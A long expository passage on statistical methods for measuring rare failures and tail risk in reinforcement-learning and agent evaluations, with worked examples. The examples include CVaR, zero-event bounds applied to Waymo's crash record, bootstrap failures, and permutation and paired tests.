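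### Drops within a run and differences between runs

A learner can also get worse after it has become good. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) trained the algorithm TD3 to balance a simulated pendulum. TD3 found policies with the maximum score of 1,000, but a later policy could be arbitrarily bad, even at the next evaluation. Each evaluation averaged 100 episodes, so bad luck in testing probably doesn't explain these collapses.

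In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics that measure this kind of instability. The table shows an invented learning curve with ten evaluations, each giving the mean return of the current policy. *Drawdown* is the current score minus the best score so far.

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −8 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
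| Change | | +10 | +8 | +4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | +7 | +2 | 0 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of their metrics apply to a single run:

- *Spread within the run* is the interquartile range of the changes, calculated within a sliding window. Using changes instead of scores means that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. If we treat the whole curve as one window, the range is from −3 to +7, or 10 points.
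- *Short-term risk* is the CVaR of the changes. The average of the worst 20% is −3.
- *Long-term risk* is the CVaR of the drawdown. The worst 20% are −9 and −6, which average −7.5.

Short-term risk makes this curve look fairly stable because no single drop is larger than 3 points, but drawdown shows that the learner lost 9 points over three evaluations. If the score had fallen from 14 to 5 in one step, the worst change between evaluations would also have been −9.

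Two further metrics compare runs. The first is the interquartile range of their performance at the same stage of training, after smoothing out short fluctuations. The second is the CVaR of their final performance. Neither includes harm during learning, but an evaluator could also calculate the CVaR of the runs' total hazards.

Chan and colleagues tried the metrics on five algorithms for controlling simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every metric measured during training. Both did relatively poorly on the metrics for finished policies. The researchers also compared four variants of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, on 60 Atari games with five runs per game. Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability metrics.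 With only five runs, a CVaR across runs at any level up to 20% is just the result of the worst run. They converted the results to rankings, which show which algorithm is more reliable but not by how much.

### The same metrics in network defence

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) apply some of these metrics to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They asked whether agents learn better from a detailed reward, with penalties for many events, or from a sparse one that responds to only one or two outcomes. They trained agents 25 times in each setting and tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes.

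To compare agents trained on different rewards, they counted the machines an attacker controlled. An attacker can take over a machine in the middle of a step and lose it before the simulator calculates the reward, so they counted in the middle and at the end of each step and used the higher number.

In the simpler of the two simulators, one sparse reward penalised the agent only when the attacker held every machine. Its training curves were very steady, with a within-run spread of 0.00009. A second sparse reward, which also gave a point whenever the whole network was clean, had a similar spread of 0.00008. But the attacker held an average of 10.3 machines against agents trained on the first reward and 2.0 against those trained on the second. Low variation can mean that an agent is consistently bad, so it is informative only alongside a measure of performance.

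The second simulator, *MiniCAGE*, models a company network with 13 machines. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Reward used in training | Average machines compromised | Average in the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points for a mostly clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, with a penalty for an attack on the main server | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Standard detailed reward | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce better and less risky agents. In MiniCAGE, the averages support the claim that the agents are better, but the tail figures contradict the claim that they are less risky. Attackers also disrupted the main server more often against agents trained on the first reward, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 for the standard reward. However, the agents trained on the first reward let attackers gain far fewer privileged positions on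 other important machines. An operator who cares most about the main server would probably choose the standard reward, despite its worse average.

### Failed runs behind a mean curve

Researchers often plot the mean of several runs with a shaded band of one standard error on each side. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the runs still differ widely.

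Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 fail and score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard error is about 37. A band of one standard error around the mean, from 523 to 597, contains no runs. A band of one standard deviation, from 193 to 927, still leaves out every failed run. The mean curve therefore suggests moderate success, even though every run either succeeds or fails.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in a real task. They trained the algorithm PPO 100 times to swing up a simulated pendulum, and a band of one standard deviation did not include the 30% of runs that failed. Small samples can also mislead. On two of their tasks, Tomilin and colleagues got a narrower confidence interval from three runs than from 20, because the first three happened to have similar results.

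Tanaka and Mahmood instead score each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so the score includes the learning period, unlike a final score. They then divide the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these scores by the range of possible scores. In the example with 70 successes and 30 failures, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the result is 80%.

They also plot every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, instead of averaging the runs at each moment. Each highlighted line shows one actual run, so a reader can see whether a learner that did poorly learned slowly, never learned or collapsed.

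They compared four algorithms on 48 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. The table gives averages over tasks, as percentages of the possible range. The first two columns cover all 48 tasks, and the last covers 21.

| Algorithm | Median run | 5th-percentile run | Spread from 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 28.9 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 26.4 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
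| TD-MPC | 39.8 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC2 has a slightly better median than TD-MPC, but TD-MPC has a better 5th percentile and less spread. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded 27 tasks from the spread comparison because at least one algorithm failed on them even in its 95th-percentile run, and runs that all fail have little spread. TD-MPC failed in this way on 17 of the 48 tasks, so its low spread does not mean it learns reliably on every task.

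Like other percentile methods, this one doesn't show how bad the worst runs are, and it needs many runs. With only five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the minimum and maximum, but a plot of all five is still more informative than a mean with a band.

### How plotting and selection distort the tail

Smoothing makes a learning curve easier to read but hides brief collapses. If a learner scores 14, 14, 5, 14 and 14, a moving average over three evaluations never falls below 11, so the worst drawdown shrinks from 9 points to 3. Tessler and colleagues left their curves unsmoothed for this reason. Tanaka and Mahmood divide each run into 100 blocks and average the episodes within each block. For PPO, a block covers 100,000 steps, so the plots of their highlighted runs can also hide short failures.

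Infrequent evaluation has a similar effect. In the earlier table, testing the learner only at the even-numbered points, or only at the odd-numbered points, would give a worst drawdown of −6 instead of −9. Chan and colleagues therefore compare drawdowns only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency. They consider their other metrics unbiased by frequency unless performance is cyclical, but this seems too optimistic for short-term risk, because they divide each change by the time between evaluations. If a learner drops 9 points at one evaluation and recovers by the next, testing half as often either misses the drop or halves it to 4.5 points per original interval.

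Choosing the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, makes the tail look even better. If a learner saves 20 checkpoints that all take the short route, and an evaluator tests each one for ten drives, there is a 58% chance that at least one completes all ten without a crash. An evaluator who picked that checkpoint and reported the same ten drives would give 32 for both the mean and the 10% CVaR, when the true values are 20.4 and −11.8. Selecting a checkpoint is reasonable, but the evaluator should retest it on new episodes.

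The best training run can perform much better than the average one. In a simulated network of 50 machines where attacker and defender moved in random order, Bates and colleagues' agents trained on one sparse reward left an average of 27.0 machines compromised, but the best of the 25 runs left 0.94. A company that can train 25 times and retest the best policy on fresh trials could deploy that policy, while one that trains only once should expect a result closer to the average.

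## How many episodes does it take to measure a tail?

A company that retests its best policy on fresh episodes has to decide how many to run. A hundred episodes are often enough for a rough estimate of the mean, but only about ten will come from the worst 10% of the distribution and about one from the worst 1%. The simplest case is a single fixed policy whose episodes are independent and start from the same mix of situations it will meet in use. Comparing policies or pooling episodes from several training runs takes more.

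### Hazards that never appear

Suppose an evaluator doesn't know the rules of the grid and tests whether the detour is safe. If the detour had a hidden 1% crash risk per trip, she would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no crashes in her first 100 trips. She would need 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

We can turn this around to find out what a clean record proves. After n trips without a crash, we look for the crash rate U at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

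(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any rate above U would make the clean record even less likely, so U is a 95% upper limit. For 100 trips, U is 2.95%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = −2.996, and for small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about 3/n. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, slightly overstates the exact limit. It gives 3% for 100 trips, and 30% for ten trips instead of 26%.

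The credal sets of Löhr and colleagues use 0.15 instead of 0.05, so their highest plausible risk is an 85% upper limit. After eight safe visits, this limit is 21%, compared with 31% for the 95% limit.

"95% confidence" means that if evaluators calculate U in many tests, it will be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. It doesn't mean that this policy's crash rate has a 95% probability of being below U. To make that kind of claim, an evaluator has to start with probabilities for the possible rates. If she considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, 100 trips without a crash give her a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.92%, so the two approaches nearly agree here.

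Ruling out a large risk takes few episodes. Ten crash-free trips on the detour are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is below the short route's 27.1%. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the target rate. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours this way would take about 3 billion hours without such an error.

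The evaluator also has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose she plans 299 trips to show that the crash rate is below 1%, and sees one crash. With one crash allowed, the same claim needs 473 trips, so she might run another 174 and pass the policy if there are no more crashes. Each test would have an error rate of 5% if planned from the start. But extending the test gives the policy a second chance to pass, so a policy with a true crash rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time.

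### Deaths per hundred million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-event formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require 3.9 million miles without one.

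The formula assumes that events are independent, but two people can die in the same crash. Driverless Future, a blog on self-driving cars, argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the requirement to 291 million miles. The choice of confidence level has a larger effect. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, the original figure falls to about 64 million miles.

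Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But *Data*, a news report on Waymo's crash record, describes a death during those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. By the same method, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and any further deaths would raise it again.

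The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's streets because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Waymo compares its crashes that cause a serious injury or death with human benchmarks for the same cities. In three cities it reports no such crashes, or 100% fewer than human drivers would have had. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's figures.

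| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | 95% upper limit for Waymo | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15% |

The same "100% fewer" is strong evidence in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta, where a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a clean record about one time in seven. Whether Austin's limit falls below the human rate depends on the type of confidence interval. The limits in the table are one-sided, with a 5% chance of error. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7 and raises Austin's limit to about 0.175, just above the human rate.

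Waymo's overall result doesn't depend on these details. Waymo had three serious crashes across its five cities, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmarks. That puts the upper limit on its serious-crash rate at 0.03 per million miles, against a human rate of 0.21. The main doubt is whether the benchmarks are right, since Waymo calculated them itself.

### Once failures start to appear

When a test does produce failures, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many there are. If failures are rare and independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x times the estimated rate, where x is the number of failures. With 96 failures, the margin is about 20% of the estimated rate, and halving it takes four times as many failures.

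Kalra and Paddock use this to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. They get 8.8 billion miles, which would take their fleet of 100 cars about 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. These calculations treat the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

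Simulated episodes are much easier to collect than road miles, but measuring a rare failure can still take too many of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 330,000 episodes, more than it took to train the agent, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. An evaluator who ran 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

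They then asked how many episodes it takes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability. On the humanoid task, random testing needed about 510,000. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The estimate is more than three times too low if there are no failures or just one, and the chance of that is 5% when the expected number of failures is 4.74. At one failure in 110,000 episodes, expecting 4.74 failures takes about 520,000 episodes. Even this rough estimate therefore takes over 50% more episodes than seeing a single failure with the same probability.

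Random testing can also fail to separate good policies from bad ones. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training, 36 never failed during the evaluation. All 36 had an estimated failure rate of zero, so someone looking for the safest could only pick one at random, even though some were clearly worse than others. A method that concentrated on difficult starting positions found a policy more than three times as reliable as the average random pick.

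### What the lowest observed return estimates

A test of 10 episodes has a 10% chance of including an event that happens in 1% of episodes. With 100 episodes the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. This is why the observed minimum tends to fall as a test gets longer.

If returns vary continuously, on average 1/(n + 1) of the distribution lies below the lowest of n returns. The minimum of 10 episodes therefore estimates roughly the 9th percentile, the minimum of 100 estimates the 1st, and the minimum of 1,000 estimates the 0.1th, but none of them estimates the worst case. If two teams test the same policy, one for 10 episodes and the other for 100, each of the 110 returns is equally likely to be the lowest, so the team that ran 100 episodes will report the worse minimum about 91% of the time.

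If the tests have already finished, the evaluator can correct for this by averaging the minimum over every possible set of 10 returns from the longer test's 100. This gives the exact average minimum that the longer test would have produced with only 10 episodes. But she can't predict from 10 episodes what the minimum of 100 would have been, because that depends on a part of the tail that the short test probably missed.

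The lowest return observed so far can still support a precise claim, because the zero-event formula applies to any event, including a return below that minimum. After 299 episodes, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of future episodes will return less than the observed minimum. After 59 episodes, the figure is 5%. Neither bound limits how far below the minimum those returns might fall.

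### Intervals for a percentile

The same kind of counting gives a confidence interval for any percentile, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If returns vary continuously, each return in a sample of 100 episodes has a 10% chance of falling at or below the true 10th percentile, so the number that do, N, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10.

The 5th smallest return is above the true 10th percentile only if N is 4 or less, which has a probability of 2.4%. The 17th smallest is at or below the true percentile only if N is 17 or more, which has a probability of 2.1%. In the remaining 95.6% of tests, the true percentile lies between these two returns. If several episodes have the same return, the interval is still valid, and its confidence is at least 95.6%.

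On the short route, a typical set of 100 drives has 8 returns of −12, 9 of −11, 10 of −10 and 73 of 32. The 5th smallest is −12 and the 17th is −11, so the 10th percentile is known to within a point. But the same method puts the 25th percentile between the 17th and 34th smallest returns, which are −11 and 32. The observed crash rate of 27% is too close to 25% for the evaluator to tell whether the 25th percentile is a crash or an arrival.

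For the 1st percentile, 100 episodes are too few to give a lower limit, because even the smallest return is below the true 1st percentile only 63% of the time. They do give an upper limit: the 1st percentile is at or below the 4th smallest return with 98% confidence. The evaluator can therefore show that the 1st percentile is at least as bad as a certain level, but she can't limit how much worse it might be. To do that, she has to run more episodes or know a lower bound on returns, such as the −12 that follows from the rules of the grid.

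A method called the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band* covers all percentiles at once. For any return, the share of the n test episodes at or below it differs from the true share by some amount, and the largest such difference is at most ε with probability at least

1 − 2·exp(−2nε²)

With n = 100 and 95% confidence, the band's half-width ε is 0.136. The share of observed returns at or below the true 10th percentile could then be anything from 0 to 23.6%. The band therefore puts the upper limit for that percentile at the 24th smallest return, compared with the 17th from the binomial method, and gives no lower limit. The band has the same width everywhere, although observed shares vary much less near the ends of the distribution than in the middle.

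| Percentile | Episodes needed for a lower limit, binomial method | Episodes needed for a lower limit, band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 36 | 185 |
| 5th | 72 | 738 |
| 1st | 368 | 18,445 |
| 0.1th | 3,688 | About 1.8 million |

The table uses two-sided 95% intervals, so the 1st percentile needs 368 episodes instead of 299. The band needs more episodes than the binomial method, but it lets the evaluator choose the percentile after seeing the results. With the binomial method, she has to choose it beforehand or correct for having looked at several.

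### The standard error of CVaR

The usual estimate of CVaR averages the worst episodes of the test, such as the ten most costly of Tetteh and Fleming's 100. When the chosen fraction is not a whole number of episodes, Löhr and colleagues round up, so their 10% CVaR over 25 episodes averages the worst three, or 12%. Giving the third-worst episode half weight would make the fraction exactly 10%.

It is tempting to treat those ten episodes as an ordinary sample and calculate their standard error in the usual way. This makes the estimate look too precise, because it ignores uncertainty about where the tail begins. For a large number of episodes n, a worst fraction α and a percentile v at the edge of the tail, the variance of the estimate is approximately

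[V(tail) + (1 − α)·(v − CVaR)²] / (αn)

where V(tail) is the variance of returns within the worst fraction. The formula requires that variance to be finite, and v to be the only value that could count as the percentile. The second term comes from the uncertain boundary. If returns follow a normal distribution, leaving it out makes the standard error of the 10% CVaR about a third too small. With the term included, the standard error is 1.9 times that of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes nearly four times as many episodes.

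A wider tail usually contains more data, but it isn't always easier to measure. For 100 drives on the short route, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Measure | True value | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% CVaR | −11.8 | 0.3 |
| 30% CVaR | −6.8 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 20.4 | 1.9 |

The worst ten drives are almost always crashes, which all have about the same return. The worst thirty include a few arrivals in a typical test and none in an unlucky one, and each arrival in place of a crash raises the average by more than a point.

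The formula also relies on the test having sampled bad episodes representatively. In Tetteh and Fleming's test of a policy with two hazards, six of 100 episodes went over budget, and they account for most of its CVaR of 116. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of such episodes is 2.2% to 12.6%. If they were always about as bad as these six, the true CVaR could be from roughly 50 to more than 175. The policy with one hazard had a CVaR of 40.9, so its advantage may be much smaller than the two estimates suggest.

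### Why the estimate is optimistic on average

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the CVaR of returns as the maximum, over all thresholds v, of an expression that contains a mean. To estimate CVaR from a test, we replace that mean with the average over the test's episodes. For any fixed v, the result is right on average, but we then pick the v that gives the highest value in this particular test. That value is at least as high as the value at the true percentile, which equals the true CVaR on average, so any bias makes the estimated CVaR of returns too high. For costs, the signs reverse and the formula takes a minimum, as in the version that Löhr and colleagues use, so any bias makes the estimated tail cost too low.

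Suppose an evaluator estimates the short route's 10% CVaR from ten drives. The estimate is then the lowest return, which will be −12 in 57% of such tests, −11 in 28%, −10 in 11% and 32 in the 4% without a crash. These estimates average −9.6, compared with a true CVaR of −11.8. Most are close to the true value, and nearly all of the upward bias comes from the few tests without a crash. With 100 drives, the bias is less than 0.1 points.

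The bias matters more when disasters are rarer. Averaging over many short tests can't remove it, since each test has the same bias. One test of 1,000 episodes is therefore better than averaging the CVaR estimates from a hundred tests of ten episodes each.

### Guarantees need a floor

No finite test can put a lower limit on CVaR when returns have no lower bound. For example, an event that occurs in 0.05% of episodes has a 95% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 episodes, but if its return were minus a million, it would lower the 10% CVaR by about 5,000 points.

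If the lowest possible return is known, it is possible to guarantee a bound on the tail for any number of episodes. In 2007, David Brown proved bounds on the error of a CVaR estimate that require both a lowest and a highest possible return. Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published another pair of bounds in 2019, and the one that limits how bad the tail can be requires only the lowest return. It starts from a one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band and assumes the worst distribution the band allows, in which a share ε of all episodes have the worst possible outcome.

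Tetteh and Fleming's result on the running task *HalfCheetah* shows how demanding such a guarantee is. Their OQ-SAC policies had a CVaR of zero, so none of the 100 test episodes for each policy had any cost. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and a step costs either 0 or 1, so no episode can cost more than 1,000. For one of these policies:

- By the zero-event formula, at most 2.95% of episodes have any cost, with 95% confidence. If all of those cost 1,000, the 10% CVaR would be 295, nearly 12 times the budget of 25.
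- The one-sided band has ε = 0.122, which is more than the whole worst 10%. Thomas and Learned-Miller's limit is therefore 1,000, which the evaluator knew before running any episodes.

Guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 25 would take 1,197 cost-free episodes with the zero-event formula and about 240,000 with the band. The band is wasteful here for the same reason as with extreme percentiles, but it also works when the test has produced a range of costs, where the zero-event formula uses less of the data.

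Both limits are very pessimistic. A robot that briefly exceeds its speed limit is unlikely to stay above it for all 1,000 steps, and the other two OQ-SAC policies also had clean records. If the evaluator could show that no episode can have a cost above 100, the first limit would fall from 295 to about 30. Learning more about how bad an episode can get may therefore lower the limit as much as running many more episodes.

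### Where the bootstrap fails

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to calculate confidence intervals when no simple formula is available. The evaluator draws 100 episodes at random from the 100 she ran, allowing repeats, and recalculates her measure. After doing this thousands of times, she uses the spread of the results to estimate how much the measure would vary between real tests. This usually works well for a mean.

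The bootstrap fails for the minimum. A resample of a 100-episode test can't contain a return lower than the lowest one observed, and it includes that lowest return with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Otherwise its minimum is higher. A real second test of 100 episodes would have a lower minimum half of the time, if returns vary continuously. The bootstrap interval stops at the observed minimum, although the true worst case is probably lower. Running more episodes doesn't solve the problem, because the 63% hardly changes as the number of episodes grows.

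Extreme percentiles have the same problem. With 100 episodes, the estimated 1st percentile is the lowest return, so its bootstrap interval can't extend below that value. Bootstrap intervals for the 10th percentile are much more reliable, because the test normally includes several returns on each side of it.

For rare events, a bootstrap interval can have zero width. If 100 trips on the detour are all crash-free, every resample is too, so the interval for the crash rate runs from 0 to 0, even though the exact upper limit is 2.95%. The interval for the *HalfCheetah* policy's tail cost would also run from 0 to 0.

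CVaR has the same weakness when a rare event dominates the tail. Suppose a policy returns −1,000 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so that its 10% CVaR is −100. In 37% of 100-episode tests, the −1,000 return never occurs and the bootstrap interval contains only 0. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true CVaR at most 63% of the time, however many resamples the evaluator draws.

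## How can a difference between two procedures be told from chance?

If two policies are tested independently and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is less certain than either score alone. Two identical policies will therefore often seem to differ. The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on the number of independent repetitions, which is easy to miscount.

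### Runs or episodes

Testing a finished policy takes many episodes, but testing a learning algorithm takes many training runs, because all the episodes from one run depend on what that run happened to learn.

The overlap can waste most of the data. Let c be the correlation between episodes of the same run, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between runs. For estimating a mean, R runs of S episodes are then worth this many independent episodes:

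R × S / (1 + (S − 1) × c)

With five runs of 100 episodes and a correlation of 0.05 between episodes in the same run, the effective sample size is 500/5.95, or about 84. Increasing the test to 1,000 episodes per run raises it to 98, and adding more episodes per run can't raise it above 5/0.05 = 100. Fifty runs of ten episodes, also 500 in total, give an effective sample size of 345. An evaluator who treated the original 500 episodes as independent would get a standard error 2.4 times too small. Hazards can be more correlated within runs than returns are, for example if one bad run causes most of the crashes.

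*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the same mistake with programs written by language models. One agent submits a single program that passes four of its ten tests, and another submits one that passes two of five. A standard formula estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each test counts as an attempt, the formula gives 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second, even though each agent made only one attempt, which failed most of its tests.

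The bootstrap can account for variation both between runs and between episodes if the evaluator resamples in two stages. For each procedure, she draws five runs at random from the five she has, allowing repeats, and then draws 100 episodes from each drawn run. She calculates CVaR or any other measure for both procedures and takes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% interval.

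Five runs are still very few. If an algorithm produces a dangerous policy in one run out of five on average, a set of five runs has a 33% chance of containing no dangerous policy, and bootstrapping those runs will not reveal the danger.

### Comparing hazard rates

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose an evaluator wants 80% power and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the true hazard rates are p and q, the number of independent episodes she needs for each procedure is about

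7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| True hazard rates | Episodes for each procedure |
| --- | --- |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Detecting a doubled hazard rate takes ten times as many episodes when hazards are ten times rarer, because the comparison needs roughly the same number of hazards, about 23 for one procedure and 46 for the other. Learning procedures need even more episodes because hazards within a training run are correlated. If the test uses 100 episodes per run and the within-run correlation is 0.05, distinguishing a 1% hazard rate from a 2% rate takes about 13,800 episodes, or 138 training runs, for each algorithm.

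When hazards are few, different statistical tests can also give different answers. Suppose one policy has 3 hazards in 200 episodes and another has 10 in 200. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. This gives a *p-value* of 0.048, meaning two identical policies would produce a gap at least this large 4.8% of the time.

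*Fisher's exact test* avoids the normal approximation. It holds the total at 13 hazards and calculates how likely each split between the procedures would be if every episode were equally likely to have a hazard. A split at least as uneven as 3 and 10 has a probability of 8.7%, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level by this test.

The tests disagree partly because there are only a few possible splits. With 13 hazards, Fisher's test requires a split at least as uneven as 2 and 11, which would occur by chance only 2% of the time, so the test is stricter than its 5% label suggests. The normal test counts a split of 3 and 10 as a difference, which makes it too lenient for this total. If one policy has no hazards in 200 episodes, the other must have at least six before Fisher's test finds a difference.

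An interval is more useful here than choosing between the two p-values. The second policy's observed hazard rate is 3.3 times the first's, and an exact 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 19, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one. If the policies are otherwise equal, an operator who must choose now should still prefer the first, but more testing would be worthwhile.

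### Comparing tails by shuffling

A *permutation test* works for a percentile, CVaR or almost any other measure. For two tests of 100 episodes each, an evaluator can:

1. calculate the difference in 10% CVaR between the two policies
2. mix all 200 episodes and deal them at random into two groups of 100
3. calculate the difference in CVaR between those groups
4. repeat the last two steps thousands of times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one

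That share is the p-value. Fisher's test is a permutation test on the number of hazards, with a formula in place of the shuffling.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two policies have identical distributions of return, which is a stronger condition than having the same CVaR. The two plans described earlier both have a 10% CVaR of 0, but plan A always returns 0, while plan B returns −10 with probability 5% and 10 otherwise. With 100 episodes of each, a permutation test at the 5% level would find a difference in CVaR about 32% of the time (calculated from the possible numbers of bad episodes). This happens because shuffling makes CVaR look more stable than it is. Among plan B's own episodes, each extra bad one replaces a return of 10 in the tail and lowers the CVaR by 2 points. In a shuffled group, it replaces one of plan A's zeros and lowers the CVaR by only 1 point.

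The test correctly indicates that these plans differ, but reading the result as evidence that one has a worse CVaR would be a mistake. In large samples, dividing each difference by its estimated standard error usually corrects this problem.

In a permutation test of learning procedures, the evaluator has to shuffle whole runs. With three runs of each algorithm, the six runs can be assigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the groups in the most extreme assignment gives an equally extreme one, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and the test can't reach the 5% level however different the algorithms are. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs of each and 0.008 with five.

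A tail average can also depend on a single outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 had a worse 20% CVaR than Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.720 against 0.799. If one of GPT-5's ten worst runs had scored 0.8 instead of zero, its CVaR would have been 0.800 and the gap would have disappeared. A complete failure is important evidence about GPT-5, but another 50 runs could easily include one more or one fewer.

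### When shared seeds help

An evaluator can run two policies from the same starting positions and on the same layouts, then compare them within each pair of episodes. This removes the differences in difficulty that affect both policies. If their returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across pairs, the evaluator needs a fifth as many episodes to estimate the difference in means as precisely as with separate tests.

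Pairing can be enough to tell a difference between 3 hazards and 10 from chance. Suppose two policies faced the same 200 starts. Both had a hazard on three of them, and only the second had a hazard on seven others. If the policies were equally dangerous, each of those seven hazards would be equally likely to occur under either policy, and the chance that all seven would occur under the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. If the two sets of hazards didn't overlap at all, the split would be 3 to 10, with a p-value of 9.2%. The totals are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports only totals leaves out information the test needs.

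Sharing a seed doesn't always produce a useful pair. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but after two agents take different actions, the same number may set the weather in one run and another driver's behaviour in the second. Pairing helps most when the starting situation accounts for much of the variation, as it probably does in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks. It helps less when two learning algorithms share a training seed, because their experiences soon diverge.

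To test paired results, the evaluator randomly swaps the two labels within each pair instead of shuffling all the episodes. For a mean difference, this amounts to randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. Zhang and colleagues used such a test, with 20 seeds, to see whether agents do worse when faults in their data service escalate during an episode than when the average fault level stays the same throughout. GPT-5 did slightly worse with escalating faults, by 0.011 (p = 0.034). But when they checked its submitted records against the correct ones, the effect was approximately zero. The original scoring program also graded the agent's account of its own work, and the difference came entirely from such features. A significant result shows only that the scores differ, so the evaluator also needs to check what produces them.

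### Many comparisons and repeated checks

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in that experiment. If escalation had no effect on any of them, three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

*Holm's correction* controls this risk. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The GPT-5 result fails the first comparison, since 0.034 is above 0.017. Zhang and colleagues did apply the correction in a later exploratory experiment that limited the number of requests agents had, and the penalty remained significant for two of the three models.

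Eight models make 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, we would still expect 1.4 pairs to differ significantly at the 5% level. Trying the mean, the minimum and CVaR at several levels adds more chances for a false positive. An evaluator can avoid many of these false positives by choosing one main measure and a short list of comparisons before testing, and labelling everything else as exploratory.

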